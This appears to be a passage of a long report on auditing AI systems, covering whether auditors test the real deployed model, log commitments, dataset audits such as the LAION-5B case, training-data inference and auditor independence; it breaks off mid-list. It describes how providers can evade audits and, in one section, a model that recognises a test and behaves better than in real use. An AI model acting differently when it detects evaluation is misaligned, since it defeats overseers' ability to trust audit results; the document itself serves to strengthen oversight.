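Beers and Toner argue that owners can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. The 2026 trials support this claim for small models and standard tests. But an owner with the right to refuse doesn't need an excuse, and in the OpenMined deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could approve or deny every question. Dailymotion could have rejected the question about suggestive videos, and Anthropic could have declined to approve AISI's code.

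A company with this right can accept the questions it expects to do well on and refuse the rest. The published results would then be accurate but could still give a misleading picture overall. PySyft gives both parties a log of what they did in a project, so a platform could publish the questions a company refused alongside the results, much as Transluce has promised to publish OpenAI's decisions on its requests. To get answers to the refused questions, Beers and Toner look to legislation that would make owners comply with important research they would rather refuse.

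## How can an auditor tell that it is testing the real system?

An auditor can have good access, sound tests and plenty of time, and still examine the wrong thing. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation ran correctly on whatever the owner supplied. Someone still has to connect that material to the system people actually use, and the connection can break in five main ways:

| Problem | Checks that can reveal it | What those checks can miss |
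|---|---|---|
| A different model answers | Comparing outputs with a reference copy; remote attestation | Slight changes, or a substitute that answers only some requests |
| The company recognises the auditor and gives special treatment | Queries from ordinary accounts; hidden audit questions | A few altered answers among many |
| The logs are selected or altered | Commitments, random checks, records from users | Events that only the company saw |
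| The company updates the system later | Regular change detection | Whether the change matters |
| The model behaves differently when it detects a test | Realistic tests; comparison with ordinary use | Clues that the auditor hasn't noticed |

Any of these problems can occur without bad faith. Facebook's ranking algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of whether the algorithm polarised users, and the company gave data with serious errors to academics in another project. An auditor needs to find such problems whatever their cause.

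### Comparing outputs

If the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the model, the simplest check is to see whether the copy and the API write the same kind of text. They won't write the same text, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
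2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from the reference copy and 10 from the API, or 250 from each.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets, D = A(reference, reference) + A(API, API) − 2 × A(reference, API), where A is the average number of matches.
5. Find out how large D gets by chance, for example by shuffling the two sets together many times. Flag the API if the real D is larger than nearly all of these.

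If one model wrote both sets, answers match as often between the sets as within them, and D is close to zero.

With this number of queries, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences were subtle. In some cases the researchers had stored the model's weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and in others they had added a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice. The test was much less likely to detect the smallest loss of precision. It always detected when a different model had been substituted, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 about 75% of the time.

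Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one company's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced text that differed from the output of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which was among the nine providers tested and among those that passed every test. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and did not share the results with any provider before publication.

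A provider can change a model's output by compressing the model or using different settings, so a flagged endpoint isn't necessarily serving the wrong model. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Resellers are a more obvious risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 research papers that had used unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They checked 24 endpoints from three of these resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. Eleven endpoints looked like a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini, for example, resembled the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

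In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, the fingerprinting tool was right 96% of the time. Model equality testing missed 18.67% of substitutions and raised false alarms on 4.67% of honest endpoints. If one endpoint in 20 served the wrong model, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false at those error rates, so an auditor should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

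A correct fingerprint isn't enough either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. Under one type of attack, the resellers' versions also scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 for the official model, so an auditor using them would have thought the model safer than it was.

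A substitute model is harder to detect when it answers only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a compressed version supplied a fifth of the answers, model equality testing flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tries to solve this by looking for individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model, which a substitute would add. Honest providers' undisclosed settings and default instructions also change outputs, but they tend to shift all the answers together. In constructed mixtures, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries.

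A model's word probabilities are better evidence than its text because they respond to very small changes in its weights. Cai and colleagues used them to detect compression that text classifiers missed. But the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic, did not return probabilities.

All these comparisons need a reference. An auditor can download Llama, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has an independent copy of their closed models. The best substitute is often a second route to the same company's model. An embedded evaluator could send the same prompts to the checkpoint it is examining and, through an ordinary account, to the public product. If the outputs differ, the evaluator can ask the company which of its safeguards or settings accounts for the difference.

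### Hiding the auditor's questions

Companies often know who is querying their systems. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the problem look smaller even though Meta had not applied a general filter for scams.

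Rigging a fairness audit takes even less interference. If an auditor asks about 200 people from each of two groups and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, the company could pass by changing only two of its 400 answers.

An auditor can guard against being recognised by making its queries look like ordinary traffic, spreading them over time and across ordinary customer accounts and writing them the way customers write. This doesn't suit every audit, because a regulator may have to announce itself and an evaluator who needs a version without safeguards can't pose as a customer. Such auditors can still repeat part of the test covertly and compare the answers.

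Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide the questions even in an announced audit:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor retrieves a random sample by "private information retrieval". It sends an encrypted request, and the company's computer processes the whole database without learning which answers the auditor wanted.
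4. The sample includes some check questions, whose true answers the auditor has already obtained elsewhere, for example from the public API.

The company can no longer alter only the answers that count. To pass reliably, it has to alter many more across the whole set, which makes it more likely to alter the answer to a check question. Retrieval is fast, taking about 0.12 seconds per request from a one-gibibyte database.

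The researchers calculated the benefit for several datasets, assuming that a company wanted to hide half of its unfairness. For race in the COMPAS data, the company would have to alter 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 check questions, the chance of catching it rose from 68% to 90%. But for a hate speech dataset in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is of little use. Cheating is easier when a group is small because changing a few answers moves the group's average a lot.

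The protocol also depends on the check questions, because the company could commit to a full set of invented answers. Only a comparison with the answers real users receive would expose them. Seeing inside the model can also help, as Goyal and colleagues' experiment showed.

### What a flexible model can hide

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor cannot choose questions whose answers reveal how a sufficiently flexible model treats everyone. They consider a company that answers honestly during the audit and later switches to a new model, which must give the same answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor knows the type of model the company uses, such as a decision tree, and wants to know how much the fairness gap could change.

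If the type is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, each answer reveals nothing about the others. The distance between the highest and lowest possible gap is then

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. Say there are 1,000 applicants in each group, the auditor asks about 100 from each, and the model approves half of both samples. The audited gap is zero. The new model could approve all of the other 900 applicants in the first group and none in the second, giving approval rates of 95% and 5%. It could also do the reverse. The gap could be anywhere from −90 to +90 points, a range of 1.8, as the formula gives.

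The formula contains only the number of people in each group, so it makes no difference which people the auditor picks, and no strategy beats random sampling. To do better, the auditor must know the type of model, but even that isn't enough if the type is too flexible. Godinot and colleagues also tested linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision tree on three datasets, and found that more flexible models left more room for manipulation.

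This is a worst case. A lender that approved everyone in one group would lose money, and a second random sample would immediately expose the switch. Ordinary sampling is still a valid way to measure the model that is answering now. But the result shows that a company can satisfy a known list of questions and behave very differently elsewhere, so a fixed public test set offers little protection.

An auditor can check a system's answers against knowledge of its own. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) gave the auditor a dataset with correct answers, collected independently of the company. A company that changes its system's answers to look fair will usually make more of them wrong. If the error rate is higher than a good model's should be, the auditor has grounds to suspect manipulation.

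The dataset has to stay private. If the company knows what is in it, the company can choose answers that are both fair and plausible, and the researchers proved that it will then always escape detection. Even a private dataset gives limited protection. In tests on celebrity photographs and US census records, manipulation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Asking more questions could bring this close to zero only on an easy task, telling whether a person was smiling. On harder tasks, honest models also make many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate errors that a dishonest company can exploit. Some concealment remained possible even with 5,000 questions.

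### Commitments to weights and logs

Cryptographic commitments fix the evidence before anyone knows what the auditor will check. A company can start an audit by committing to its weights.

A company could still commit to one file and serve another. Remote attestation can reveal the switch if it covers the chips that answer customers and includes the fingerprint of the model they have loaded. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, the protected chip produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of under 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. They see adoption as the main obstacle, because providers would have to offer attestation, use serving software that outsiders can inspect and make the fingerprints available. A developer of a closed model wouldn't have to publish the weights,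 since the auditor could confirm which fingerprint belongs to the model it tested.

A company can also commit to its logs. It fingerprints each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one value covers the whole day's log, then publishes that value. To prove later that an entry was in a log of a million entries, it needs to supply only about 20 of the intermediate fingerprints. The auditor can therefore check a sample without receiving everyone's conversations.

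Any change after publication breaks the match. Changes made beforehand are harder to find. Suppose a company altered 1% of the entries before committing to them, perhaps by replacing harmful answers with refusals. Once the fingerprint is public, the auditor draws 300 entries at random and compares each with independent evidence of what happened. The chance of finding at least one altered entry is

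1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same 300 checks are enough whether the log has a million entries or a billion. The share of altered entries matters much more. If it is 0.1%, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding an altered entry, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. If the auditor recognises an altered entry only 80% of the time, that 95% chance falls to 91%.

For some systems, such as pymetrics' hiring models, the auditor can check an entry by running the input again. This is unreliable for language models. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several API services with randomness switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. The auditor would have to compare probabilities instead, or find a user who kept the original answer.

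The calculation applies only to entries that the company logged. If the company leaves out every conversation in which the model did something dangerous, all 300 checks will still pass, because the commitment doesn't cover the missing entries.

Volunteers could fill part of this gap by giving the auditor copies of their conversations, and the auditor could ask the company to prove that each one is in the log. If 1% of all conversations are missing and the volunteers' conversations are typical, 300 copies would again include a missing one with 95% probability. But volunteers are rarely typical, and people who use a chatbot for something illegal are unlikely to come forward. The company could claim that a volunteer invented a conversation, unless the service gives users a signed receipt. The auditor could also compare the number of log entries with billing records, which would catch missing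 paid requests but not the company's unbilled internal use.

### A model that recognises a test

An audit can pass all the checks so far and still mislead. Even if the weights are genuine and the logs are complete, the model may have detected signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar benchmark question, and behaved better than it otherwise would have. The company may not know this either.

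The auditor needs to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. It could take requests from the committed logs, remove personal details and use them as test questions. It could also look for real requests that resemble its tests. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in the test but only 90% of similar ones in the logs, the test result doesn't reflect how the product behaves. This comparison works for common behaviour, but it can't settle how a model would act in a rare situation that the logs don't yet contain. For those situations, the auditor has to rely on more realistic tests and on evidence from the model's internals.

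### When a result expires

An audit result applies to the version the auditor tested. Even a narrow update can affect behaviour on other tasks. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, and after only 42 training steps their test could usually detect a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A developer can't safely assume that an update meant to improve coding has left the results of a bias or weapons test unchanged.

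Detecting changes to a model is becoming cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues request a single token of output and track the average probabilities the API reports. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a related method for black-box APIs that compares the first token of answers collected at two times.

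These methods show that something changed, but they don't identify the model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) makes this point about one such method. A very sensitive detector will also react to changes that don't matter. The methods can miss changes outside the model, such as a change to the setting that caused the flaw METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

Continuous auditing would therefore need more than a detector:

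1. The company gives each version of the whole system an identifier, covering the weights, standing instructions, filters and monitoring, and tells the auditor before it changes any of them.
2. The auditor sends a few queries every day from ordinary accounts to catch changes that nobody announced.
3. Both sides agree beforehand which changes call for which tests. A new filter might require only a test of the safeguards, while further training might require nearly everything.
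4. The auditor writes new questions for each round, because the company may have seen the old ones.
5. The published result names the version it covers and lapses when the company makes a change that requires a new test.

The third item is the hardest to get right. If a product changes every month and each full evaluation takes the EU code's 20 business days, an auditor could spend nearly all its time on evaluations and still publish each result just before it expired. The auditor would have to retest selectively, but nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which results an update will affect.

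## How can a training dataset be audited?

An update to a model often brings new training data, and many questions about a model are really questions about that data. A dataset audit can ask:

- whether the dataset contains illegal or private material
- whether the licences allow this use, and whether the people who made or appear in the material agreed to it
- which groups and languages it represents, and how well
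- how many entries are wrong, such as photographs with the wrong caption
- whether it overlaps with the questions used to test the model, which would inflate the scores

An auditor with a copy of the data can estimate representation and error rates from a random sample, but has to search the data to find overlap with other texts, such as test questions. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) needed texts that the OLMo models had not been trained on, so they used a search tool called infini-gram to filter out any that appeared in the models' public training data. An auditor could look for test questions in the same way, although an exact search misses reworded or translated questions.

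### LAION-5B

Illegal material can be so rare that a random sample would miss it. The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began to examine the dataset in September 2023, after a tip from another researcher who had seen worrying keywords in image descriptions, according to Fortune (2023).

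The audit led to 1,008 confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material, about one for every 5.8 million links. An auditor drawing links at random would have to check some 17 million of them for a 95% chance of finding even one. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four automated methods instead:

- **Cryptographic hashes** are exact fingerprints of files, which an auditor can compare with those of known abuse images.
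- **Perceptual hashes**, from Microsoft's PhotoDNA software, stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image.
- **Nearest-neighbour searches** start from one image and find the entries most like it.
- **Classifiers** estimate from an image's content whether it is likely to be abusive.

Hash matching finds only images that child protection organisations already have on file. Thiel also found many new candidates, which outside parties then verified. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances in all, of which outside parties had validated 1,008.

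LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) reports that it cleaned the dataset by comparing fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, plus about 3,000 from Thiel. LAION already had fingerprints of its own images from an earlier study, so nobody had to open a link. It removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead.

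LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse material in the original dataset, but this holds only for material known to the organisations whose lists LAION used. Its matching relied on exact fingerprints, which would miss an altered copy of a known image, and the lists exclude images that nobody has reported.

When LAION removed links to abuse images from its dataset, publishing a list of those links would have given people a directory of the images. LAION also removed about 65 million other links that a classifier and a keyword filter had flagged, as well as links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children. Anyone with an old copy of the dataset can therefore delete whatever is missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

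Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn. One of these models, an old version of Stable Diffusion, stayed easily accessible until the company Runway ML removed it in August 2024.

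LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before Stanford published them. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can fix the problem. Earlier notice would have let LAION take the dataset down before people learned from the news where to look, though it could not have recalled copies already downloaded.

### Missing and wrong licences

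Developers often download datasets in large bundles without knowing where each part came from. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. Legal and AI experts, with some help from software, traced each dataset to its sources and recorded its licence and conditions. They found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of the licences and had an error rate above 50%.

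A hosting site may list a dataset as free for any purpose when its creator allows only academic use, so a company that relies on the site could break the licence without knowing it. The Data Provenance Initiative built a public tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, that lets developers filter datasets by licence conditions. Even a correctly listed licence may not cover the underlying material, because someone who compiles a million forum posts can license the compilation without owning the posts.

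Both audits were possible because the data was public. This creates a bad incentive to keep data secret, since a company that had collected the same links privately would have avoided LAION's scandal. Fortune points out that Thiel scanned only LAION-5B, so other public datasets may contain similar images, and outsiders cannot scan closed ones. Requiring the same hash matching on closed datasets would reduce the advantage of secrecy. The owner could run the auditor's code on its own servers, as Dailymotion did, without handing over any data.

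### What outsiders can learn about closed data

Outsiders have six main ways to learn what is in a dataset that its owner won't publish:

| Method | What it requires | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Usually the model's word probabilities | The model finds a text unusually familiar |
| Planted strings and watermarks | Marks added before the developer collects the text | The model learned from a copy of the marked text, with a known risk of error |
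| Verbatim extraction | Ordinary queries | The model has memorised a passage |
| Proof of training data | Checkpoints and records from the developer | The listed data produced these weights, to within a tolerance |
| Court-supervised inspection | A lawsuit | What is in the files the company produces, and sometimes how it got them |
| EU public summary | The developer's own disclosure | What the developer says its main sources were |

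Membership inference relies on the fact that a model tends to predict a text better if it has seen the text before. The auditor gives the model a passage and calculates its loss, a measure of how much each word surprised it:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to word i given the words before it. The simplest version of the method predicts that the passage was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold.

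Many early successes at detecting training data came from unfair comparisons. One common design treated old articles as texts the model had seen and articles published after its training as texts it had not. But the newer articles mention newer events, so anyone can tell the two groups apart without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, cite work in which "blind" methods that never queried the model did far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks. For a fairer comparison, they suggest using data that an open model saw before a certain point in its training and data it was due to see later. Both come from the same source, so only the model's exposure to them differs.

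The method is weak under fair conditions. Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, using texts of matching kinds, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Results improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion. Curated mathematics was much easier to detect than other material. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, scores changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best attack exceeded chance.

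A stronger attack trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, to learn how each kind behaves. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested this on models of up to 1 billion weights. The attack worked, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outside auditor couldn't afford to do the same for a leading commercial model.

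A test with an AUROC of 0.68 is even less useful when a false accusation would be serious. Suppose the scores for texts inside and outside the training data follow bell curves of equal width. If the auditor sets the threshold so that the test flags only 1% of the texts outside the training data, it will catch only about 5% of the texts inside it.

### Why membership inference is not proof

Better attacks might raise these scores, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such attack could prove use. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the same result would be unlikely if the company had left the text out. In other words, the accuser must know the false positive rate:

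FPR = P(the test accuses the company | the model never trained on this text)

Measuring that would require retraining the model many times on all of its training data except the text. The accuser doesn't know what the rest of the data was and couldn't pay for the retraining. Researchers have tried three substitutes, and each has a flaw.

Someone who claims that a model was trained on a particular text can measure how often their test wrongly flags texts written after training ended. These later texts differ from the disputed text in topic and style, so this error rate is a poor guide to how the model would treat the disputed text if it had not been trained on it.

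Comparing articles from the month before a model's training cutoff with articles from the month after largely removes the differences between older and newer texts. But the method can then test only articles from the month before the cutoff, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier. Developers also sometimes add data from after the official cutoff.

To test whether a model was trained on a published text, its author can compare the text with unpublished drafts, which can't have been in the training data. But a finished text differs from a draft, and publication leads other people to write about the work online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, but on none of the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because many other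 people have written about him.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an auditor who accuses a company of using sensitive records. The membership inference attacks tested in the paper often flagged records that merely resembled ones in the training data, so the company could discredit the auditor in court by demonstrating such mistakes.

Testing thousands of texts together reduces random error, but if the two groups of texts differ in style, a larger sample only makes that difference look more significant. An auditor can still use membership inference to decide which files to ask for.

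### Planting a string

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues recommend is for the owner of a text to create the comparison before publishing it. A newspaper could do this as follows:

1. It makes a list of 1,000 random strings, all equally likely, and draws one.
2. It hides that string in an article, for example in invisible code that only a web crawler would read.
3. When a new model comes out, it measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them.
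4. If the planted string has the lowest loss, the newspaper concludes that the model trained on the article.

If the model wasn't trained on the planted string, its ranking of the 1,000 strings doesn't depend on which one the newspaper drew, so the chance that the planted string comes first is 1 in 1,000. More generally, with N equally likely strings, the chance that the planted one ranks in the top k by coincidence is at most k/N. The test doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what else it was trained on.

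A newspaper that planted a different string in each of 1,000 articles should expect about one to rank first by luck, so it has to report all its tests. Several successes together can still be very strong evidence. If it marks 20 articles and 3 of the strings rank first, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 900,000. The newspaper should also publish a cryptographic commitment to the list and the draw before the ranking. Otherwise, it could wait for the results and then claim to have planted the top-ranked string.

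A positive result shows that the model was trained on a copy of the marked text, but not where the developer got the copy. Another site might have republished the article with its hidden code. A negative result proves little, because the developer may have stripped out the code or the model may not have memorized a string that appeared only once in its training data. The method can't help with books and articles that went online without a mark. The newspaper also needs the model's word probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

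Newer marks are harder to remove. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes marks that human readers and automated scanners don't notice, and that remained detectable after complete paraphrasing, with an AUROC above 0.86. They survive partly because they influence the text's topic. That influence may weaken the guarantee, because Zhang and colleagues assume in their calculation that the mark carries no meaning that could spread to other texts.

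A watermark spreads the mark over a whole text. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned on four watermarked datasets, and detected the watermark for all four using only the models' answers. There were no false alarms in 12 control tests on models not trained on the watermarked data. Twelve controls alone can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 22%, so the case for the method depends on its statistical design. Fine-tuning also makes detection easier, because the marked data is a much larger share of the training data than a single publisher's articles would be in a model's main training.

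For older texts, the best evidence from the model itself is verbatim extraction. If a short prompt gets the model to write out several distinctive sentences from an article, coincidence is practically impossible because the model could have continued the prompt in many other ways. A summary of a book doesn't count as evidence, since the model could have learned the plot from reviews. Extraction works only for passages that the model has memorised.

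### Proof from the training run

A developer could also prove what it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "proof of training data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The idea is related to an earlier method called proof of learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) outlines:

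1. During training, the developer saves a series of checkpoints and records which data it used between each one and the next.
2. The verifier chooses some of these intervals and repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint, using the listed data.
3. If the result differs too much from the next checkpoint, the verifier rejects the proof.

Repeating every interval would mean training the model again, so the verifier repeats only a sample. A dishonest developer might then try to invent a training history that fits the finished weights.

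Choi and colleagues add two obstacles to faking a training history. First, the developer must commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, which leaves less freedom to search for a convenient history. Second, the verifier checks the model's loss on text the developer claims to have used just before a checkpoint. This loss should be unusually low, because a model tends to overfit briefly to data it was just trained on. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning.

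Such a proof can support the claim that a developer did not use particular data, which most tests of a finished model can't do. If training on the listed data reproduces the weights, the developer probably did not also use a large secret dataset. A small one might go undetected, because repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights and the verifier has to tolerate small differences.

Until zero-knowledge proofs of training become practical, the verifier has to see the checkpoints, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The developer also has to plan for the proof before training begins. For a model that already exists, an outsider with legal powers is more likely to succeed by examining the company's files.

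### Inspection in a lawsuit

In copyright cases, American courts can make an AI company show its training data to the other side. The inspection terms resemble those of the supervised rooms that some auditors use. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its data at its San Francisco office, on a secure computer with no internet connection.

The *New York Times* and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines that the company provided. In a November 2024 letter to the court, their lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that the lawyers needed. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI denied losing any evidence and blamed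 a change that the newspapers had requested. Auditors can avoid this risk if they are able to keep a protected copy of their results.

Lawsuits can also reveal how a company obtained its data, which no test of a model can show. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

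Lawsuits have given outsiders their strongest evidence about closed datasets, but they are expensive and slow. The searches cover what is relevant to the case, so lawyers for novelists, for example, have no reason to look for medical records. Confidentiality orders can keep the findings from the public, and a settlement can end the case before a judge describes them. The company also chooses and prepares the files it produces, though it risks penalties if it hides something.

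### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, whether or not anyone sues them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum. The summary covers every stage of training, but the detail depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** the names of the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type
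- **Scraped websites:** the names of the crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video
- **User data:** whether the developer trained on it, and which products it came from
- **Total size:** one of three bands, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion

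These rules leave a lot of information undisclosed. The top of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the bottom. A novelist whose work appears only on a small website may not find that site's domain on the list, because it could easily be among the 90% of domains left out. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but doing so is voluntary.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four public summaries of training content, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule requiring these summaries on 2 August. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries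 assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

By early December, the lab, which is at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and thought that another 46 models lacked one. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives grades from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights:

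| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a developer could lose marks without breaking the law. Bria AI did well partly because it says it uses only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. The graders also can't see the training data, so a well-written false summary could get an A.

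The Commission's AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not examine whether the developer used a particular book or article. The fine for breaking the rule can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels and argues that data transparency policies often fall short of their aims.

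Enforcement has begun with requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies, including companies that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules.

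A complete list of domains would give auditors a specific claim to test. If a newspaper's planted strings turned up in a model whose training data summary didn't mention the newspaper, it could reasonably ask the developer for an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, such as a copy of the article in a public dataset. Most summaries are currently too vague for anyone to find such a contradiction.

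## Who should choose and pay the auditors, and who checks them?

An auditor with the genuine model and complete logs can still write a report that flatters the company. The most obvious reason is that an auditor chosen and paid by the company knows it can hire a more lenient one next year. Raji and colleagues reviewed research on such arrangements in other industries. In vehicle emissions testing, car owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones and were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car. Studies of credit ratings, supply chains and company accounts found similar pressures.

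An auditor that also sells other services has more to lose by displeasing a client. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who had signalled that they might buy something else later, and pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives they also offered other services to. But in one study, the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of expert reports on takeovers, though it may have lowered the fees.

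In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were also more lenient at places they had inspected before. Rotating auditors could reduce this leniency, but a new auditor knows less about the company. One study of financial audits found few benefits from rotation, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new audit partner took over.

Evaluators of the leading AI models often take no fee, but they can depend on a company in other ways. They need its permission to evaluate its next model, and some of them may want to work there. Their donors may own shares in AI companies, and their relatives or former colleagues may work for one. The company may also control what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. No single rule covers all of these problems, since banning fees doesn't prevent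 job offers and disclosing a job offer doesn't restore redacted evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Gujarat required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The trial covered 473 plants. A control group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

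1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
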